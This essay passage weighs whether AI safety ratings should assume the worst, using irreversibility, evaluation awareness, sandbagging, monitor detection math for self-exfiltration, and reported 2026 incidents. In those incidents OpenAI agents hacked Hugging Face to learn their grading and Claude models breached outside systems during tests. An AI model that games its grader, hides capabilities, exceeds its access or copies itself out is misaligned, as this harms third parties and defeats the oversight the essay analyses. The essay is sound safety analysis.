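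Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that most human projects have bounded results. A bridge collapse may kill people, but it won't kill a billion, and the builders know that before they start. Nuclear operators understand their plants so well, and have so many backups, that they can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. But the developers of the most capable AI models don't know what bounds they are working within. The three wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

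Several separate differences feed into this argument, and some are much better established than others.

### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from losing control of a superhuman AI. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, they say, and the methods then have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but often can't repair after launch.

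Toby Ord makes a related point in *The Precipice* (2020) about existential catastrophes in general, meaning events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, permanent collapse or inescapable tyranny. Because people can't recover from even one, they can't manage the risk by trial and error, and they will never have a track record to consult. Ord roughly estimated a one in ten chance that unaligned AI would cause such a catastrophe within a century.

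A full loss of control would be unrecoverable more or less by definition. The disagreement is about what would come before it. If nine in ten failures of control are recoverable, there is a 10 percent chance that the first failure is unrecoverable and a 27 percent chance that at least one of the first three is. If 99 in 100 are recoverable, those chances fall to 1 and 3 percent, and developers would probably get many opportunities to find and fix the causes.

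Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this share won't stay constant. A weak system that resists control gets caught, but a much stronger one might behave well until it could resist successfully, so lessons from the early failures might not apply to the last one. Nobody can check this in advance, so people's views on it depend heavily on how suddenly they expect AI to improve.

### Copies that nobody can recall

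A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, restrict it or add a filter. Once the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, other people can run their own copies, train away the safeguards and ignore any later fix.

Model weights can't be recalled once they are published or stolen, but this kind of irreversibility isn't new. Scientists can't recall a published method for making a pathogen more dangerous either. The irreversibility also depends on how the developer releases the model, so it is a reason for caution about publishing and securing weights, much more than about AI in general.

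The danger from a published model can fall over time even though its release can't be reversed. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of enabling a disaster in its first year. If improving defences cut that chance by a third each year, the total chance over all future years is about 3 percent. If defences never improve, it is about 18 percent over 20 years. Software companies can patch the flaws an old model can find, so its hacking ability may become much less useful to attackers. Defences against a new disease usually take longer, and people have to physically make and distribute them. A weak model's weights can't be recalled either, but the consequences of releasing them may be trivial.

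### When a clean test reassures less

Reactor fuel heats up the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may respond differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. Anthropic listed it among the limitations of its August risk report, acknowledging that it might be more common than the company believed.

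Test results are only a lower bound on what a model can do, and Collman and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Researchers have sometimes found both a worrying behaviour and signs that the model was concealing it. Tests may therefore be able to detect a given ability for only a short period, or not at all.

This matters when deciding whether to relax a rating. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, each test has a 50 percent chance of revealing it, and safe models always pass. After one clean test, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10 to 5.3 percent. After five independent clean tests, it is 0.35 percent. Suppose instead that half of the dangerous models detect every test and pass it, while the other half always fail. One clean test again lowers the chance to 5.3 percent, but further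 clean tests don't reduce it.

Mowshowitz thinks evaluation awareness undermines alignment tests most when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is when people need the tests to work. More testing of the same kind may therefore not help.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent for AI models that behave differently when tested. In 2015 US regulators found that the company had programmed the cars to detect emissions tests and fully run their pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI developers can similarly monitor models in ordinary use, or inspect a model's internal activity instead of its answers. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deceptive code and could explain it, whereas an AI model may learn such behavior without anyone intending it.

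### One model as a guide to the next

A pump that has worked for 30 years is good evidence about other pumps of the same design, but an AI model may be obsolete within months, and its successor may have abilities it lacked. In October, Anthropic warned potential investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to implement adequate safety measures, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

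Even the size of the latest step can be hard to measure. In his review of the August risk report, Mowshowitz compares two measures of Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. But on an index of general capability it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for specialised work, which would explain why the two results differ. A rater who had seen only one of them could easily misjudge how much of the experience with Mythos 5 still applied to Model 2.

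Even without rapid change, a clean record is also limited evidence of safety. If 20 equally dangerous models had caused no catastrophe, the risk per model could still be as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. That limit doesn't apply to later models if they are more capable.

Experience with earlier models is still useful. Anthropic argues that its current models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, because it trained them in similar ways to earlier models that showed no sign of it. That is reasonable evidence if the training really is similar and the company would have noticed such misalignment in the earlier models. Anthropic also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

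Some lessons should carry over to later models better than others. A company that discovers its filters weren't running has learned something about its own procedures that will still apply to the next model, but evidence that a particular model refused to help with a weapon may not.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is a special case. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because companies have to turn models into useful products and then reorganise around them.

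"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that progress will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers could expand each trial only after the previous one had proved safe enough. Hospitals learned the need for similar caution from a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the signs it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

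If this is right, people will have time to find most problems on a small scale. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and to prepare for catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

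Narayanan and Kapoor describe this future as the median outcome and don't put probabilities on it, which limits the force of their argument against a worst-case rating. Someone could agree with them about the median and still give a 5 percent chance to an unrecoverable failure, which could justify the highest rating at a high enough cost ratio. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects wouldn't make AI continuous with past technologies, but accepts that some of their policy conclusions may be right anyway.

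Resilience can reduce the number of losses that are beyond repair. For example, a country with good disease surveillance and spare vaccine capacity may recover from an outbreak that would overwhelm another country. Investing in resilience should therefore reduce the harm from a missed hazard, and with it how far raters need to bias their ratings upward.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

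Several failures of control became public that summer, and they are the best evidence so far about what such failures look like in practice.

In the most prominent incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. OpenAI said that Astra, the model it later rated Critical, was not involved.

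On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. It notified everyone affected.

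The same outside company built all four tests. It told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. These models did almost the reverse, causing real damage in what their instructions described as a test.

The UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5 was different because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic said this was standard in the institute's cyber testing at the time but no longer is. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but its actions affected real people and organisations.

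Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the documentation for earlier models. Experience with those models therefore gave some warning, but the company hadn't acted on it effectively enough.

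In response, OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then allowed them to resume case by case, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In mid-August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also extended monitoring to all tool-using training and testing of its more capable models. This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

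The new monitoring includes a small worst-case rule. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule works well here because a needless pause does little harm and staff can end it as soon as they know more.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the summer's events support their view that failures will emerge gradually. The agents were bad at hiding their actions, so the behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm, and the reaction was fierce. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They recommend investing more in those methods, making companies liable for what their agents do, and preparing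 for specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, did not expect abilities to improve so quickly in particular areas such as hacking, and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. In the original essay, they had thought that AI's benefits and risks would come mostly from deployment, and that the speed of technical progress therefore mattered less. Their concession about development and testing is significant because slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers no protection from a model that attacks someone while its developer is testing it.

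Mowshowitz is less reassured, because the incidents went unnoticed for so long. By his account, Anthropic gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times and found out only because the events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The January incident took about seven months to find, and the first search missed it.

The incidents are good evidence that failures can be visible and recoverable at the abilities models had in early and mid-2026. They are weaker evidence about what proportion of failures will be visible and recoverable, because people can count only those they detect. They also show that developers may not detect a failure until long after it happened. A delay of seven months may be tolerable if people can undo the harm.

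### Reversible and irreversible threats

Anthropic's August risk report treats threats differently depending on whether people could reverse them. Claim 5.1 covers most reversible threats from models used inside the company. Hidden software flaws are a natural example, since engineers can remove them once they know about them. Claim 5.3 covers irreversible threats, mainly a model copying itself to outside computers or continuing to run inside the company without permission or oversight. Sandbagging on safety research has a separate claim, partly because it leaves no obvious event to detect.

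For reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably have to make many attempts, many of them where the company is monitoring. The monitors would probably catch at least one, and the company would then stop the threat. Even weak monitoring can be enough if there are many attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being detected, the chance of catching at least one in 30 is about 96 percent.

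The same reasoning works less well for irreversible threats, because the company has to catch an attempt before the first success. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being detected and a 1 percent chance of succeeding unnoticed, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the model keeps trying, there is about a 9 percent chance that it succeeds before anyone catches it. Developers may be able to repair a hidden software flaw after catching a later attempt, but they can't bring back a copy of the model that has spread across the internet. If each attempt remained as likely to succeed, the monitors would have to catch every unsuccessful attempt to reduce the 9 percent to 1 percent.

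Anthropic concluded that it was "likely" to mitigate the harm in both cases, but the word implies very different levels of safety in each. A 10 percent chance of failing to stop a reversible threat may be acceptable if people can limit the damage later, but accepting the same chance for an irreversible threat requires a much better argument, or strong evidence that the model won't attempt it.

Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably prevent a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. He also saw no reason to assume that the harm would be small if Model 2 did. He pointed out that, for reversible threats, developers already detect and tolerate some misbehaviour, so the one attempt that mattered might not stand out. Anthropic's distinction between reversible and irreversible threats is still useful, and a rating system could adopt it by requiring more evidence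 to rule out the irreversible ones.

### What physicists could bound

Nuclear weapons raised the possibility of an unrecoverable disaster on the first serious test before AI did. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the fusion would spread through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against this in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first bomb test. The decision to go ahead with the test had relied on wartime calculations.

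"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compared how fast fusion could heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. It used an upper limit on how often colliding nitrogen nuclei could react. Even so, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, by a factor of about 1.6 in the least favourable case. No bomb then under consideration could have produced the conditions for that case. This was a bounding analysis of the kind the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses, and it could exclude the worst outcome without estimating its probability.

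A factor of 1.6 is not a large margin when the fate of the world is at stake. Konopinski and colleagues admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and they recommended further work. Ord compares their calculation with the one for the Castle Bravo test, in which physicists missed an important reaction. Physicists got one of these two major fusion calculations right and the other wrong, and Ord thinks that record is not nearly reliable enough when everyone's future depends on the answer.

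Collider physicists had better evidence, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. A 2008 safety review for CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, estimated that cosmic rays striking Earth had already caused as many such collisions as about 100,000 of the collider's full research programmes would.

The cosmic-ray argument still had a gap, because a dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast particles. Astronomers can see many such stars that have survived for a very long time. This evidence also avoids the flaw in the earlier collider argument, since people would still be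 here to notice if distant stars had been destroyed.

AI evaluators have no equivalent of either argument. No known physical quantity limits how capable or deceptive a model can be, and there is no natural record of superhuman AI going back billions of years. Tests of ability give a lower bound on what a model can do, but ruling out a catastrophe requires an upper bound. An evaluator can make a reasonable case that a small, old model couldn't take over the world, but that case gets weaker as models improve.

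Developers can more easily limit a model's opportunities, by deciding which computers it can reach, how many people use it and what its tools can do. OpenAI, for example, says it designed its new network controls so that breaking into one part would not be enough to reach the internet. But whether such limits hold depends partly on the model's abilities, which the limits are supposed to make irrelevant. Astra, for instance, had broken out of a hardened browser during its tests. Collman and colleagues warn that covering 99 percent of the possible routes may prevent only 1 percent of attacks by something good at finding weaknesses.

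The physics cases support assuming the worst only until someone has a good argument that the risk is bounded. Physicists found one before the collider began operating, and they didn't need to stop physics while they looked for it. AI developers who can't produce such an argument have a stronger reason to keep a high rating, but they are also much less likely to ever be able to lower it.

### What delay costs

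A long delay can also cause irreversible harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that many people are already dying from causes that a superintelligent AI might be able to cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, where a person who refuses to play is safe.

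In his simplest calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Someone who cared only about the expected length of existing people's lives should then prefer building it to never building it, as long as the risk of extinction was below about 97 percent.

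Few people will accept that conclusion, and Bostrom doesn't offer it as his overall view. The calculation counts only people who already exist, while Ord gives great weight to all the generations that extinction would prevent. The calculation also depends on AI extending lives by centuries, and it compares building superintelligence with never building it, which is rarely the choice a safety rating affects.

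A comparison with a short delay is more relevant. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the population. Suppose everyone alive when superintelligence arrives gets the same enormous benefit, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points, and waiting a month is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than about 0.05 points.

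Even on assumptions very favourable to speed, a month's delay can easily be justified if it is used for useful safety work. A delay that achieves nothing is not justified, because the people who die in that time are also lost for good. Bostrom reaches a fairly similar conclusion. He suggests moving quickly towards advanced AI and being ready to slow down near the end, when researchers can study the actual system and a brief pause would help most.

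### Sorting findings by whether people can recover

These differences apply more to some AI findings than to others. The table sorts four common findings by what a developer could still undo after rating them too low.

| Finding | What the developer could undo | What nobody could undo | Support for a worst-case rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets past a model's safeguards | Block the trick, suspend accounts | Harmful help already given | Usually weak |
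| Evidence that a model helps people make biological weapons | Add filters or restrict access | Knowledge already passed on, published weights, a pandemic | Strong |
| Deception in tests | Retrain or withdraw the model, while it is contained | The actions of a model that has escaped | Strong before giving it more access |
| Stolen weights | Close the security gap | The stolen copy | Strong before a theft, weaker after |

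Most jailbreaks should get something close to a best-estimate rating. Developers find a lot of them, can often block them within days, and need accurate ratings to decide which to fix first. But if a jailbreak works on almost any question and the model might provide serious help with a pandemic pathogen, the rating should reflect the biological danger, because people will still have whatever they learned before the jailbreak was blocked.

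The gap in Anthropic's biology filters shows that an AI failure may be only partly reversible. Anthropic could switch the filters back on and search the old conversations, which The Next Web put at 133 million exchanges. But if someone had learned how to make a weapon, neither step would have removed that knowledge.

Deception in tests matters because it weakens the evidence behind every other rating the model has received, though it doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself. While the model stays well isolated, researchers should be able to study it without treating it as though it had already escaped, and they will learn less if the rating prevents this. The case for the highest rating is much stronger when someone proposes to let the model run unsupervised, manage its own monitoring or access the weights of other models.

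For stolen model weights, the right way to rate a risk depends mostly on whether the theft has already happened. After a theft, investigators should estimate as accurately as they can what the thief can do with the model. Before one, a developer rating a weakness in its security should assume the model has the most dangerous ability the developer hasn't ruled out. A false alarm would mean paying for better security that future models will probably need anyway, while a missed hazard could put a dangerous model permanently beyond anyone's control.

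The argument for worst-case rating is strongest when a developer is deciding how to protect, or whether to publish, the weights of a model that might help someone start a pandemic. The harm could be irreversible and catastrophic, and a developer who waits can still publish later. A test could also lower the rating. Evaluators can give novices a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Researchers have no comparably direct test for whether a model is hiding something, so a high rating based on possible deception may last much longer.
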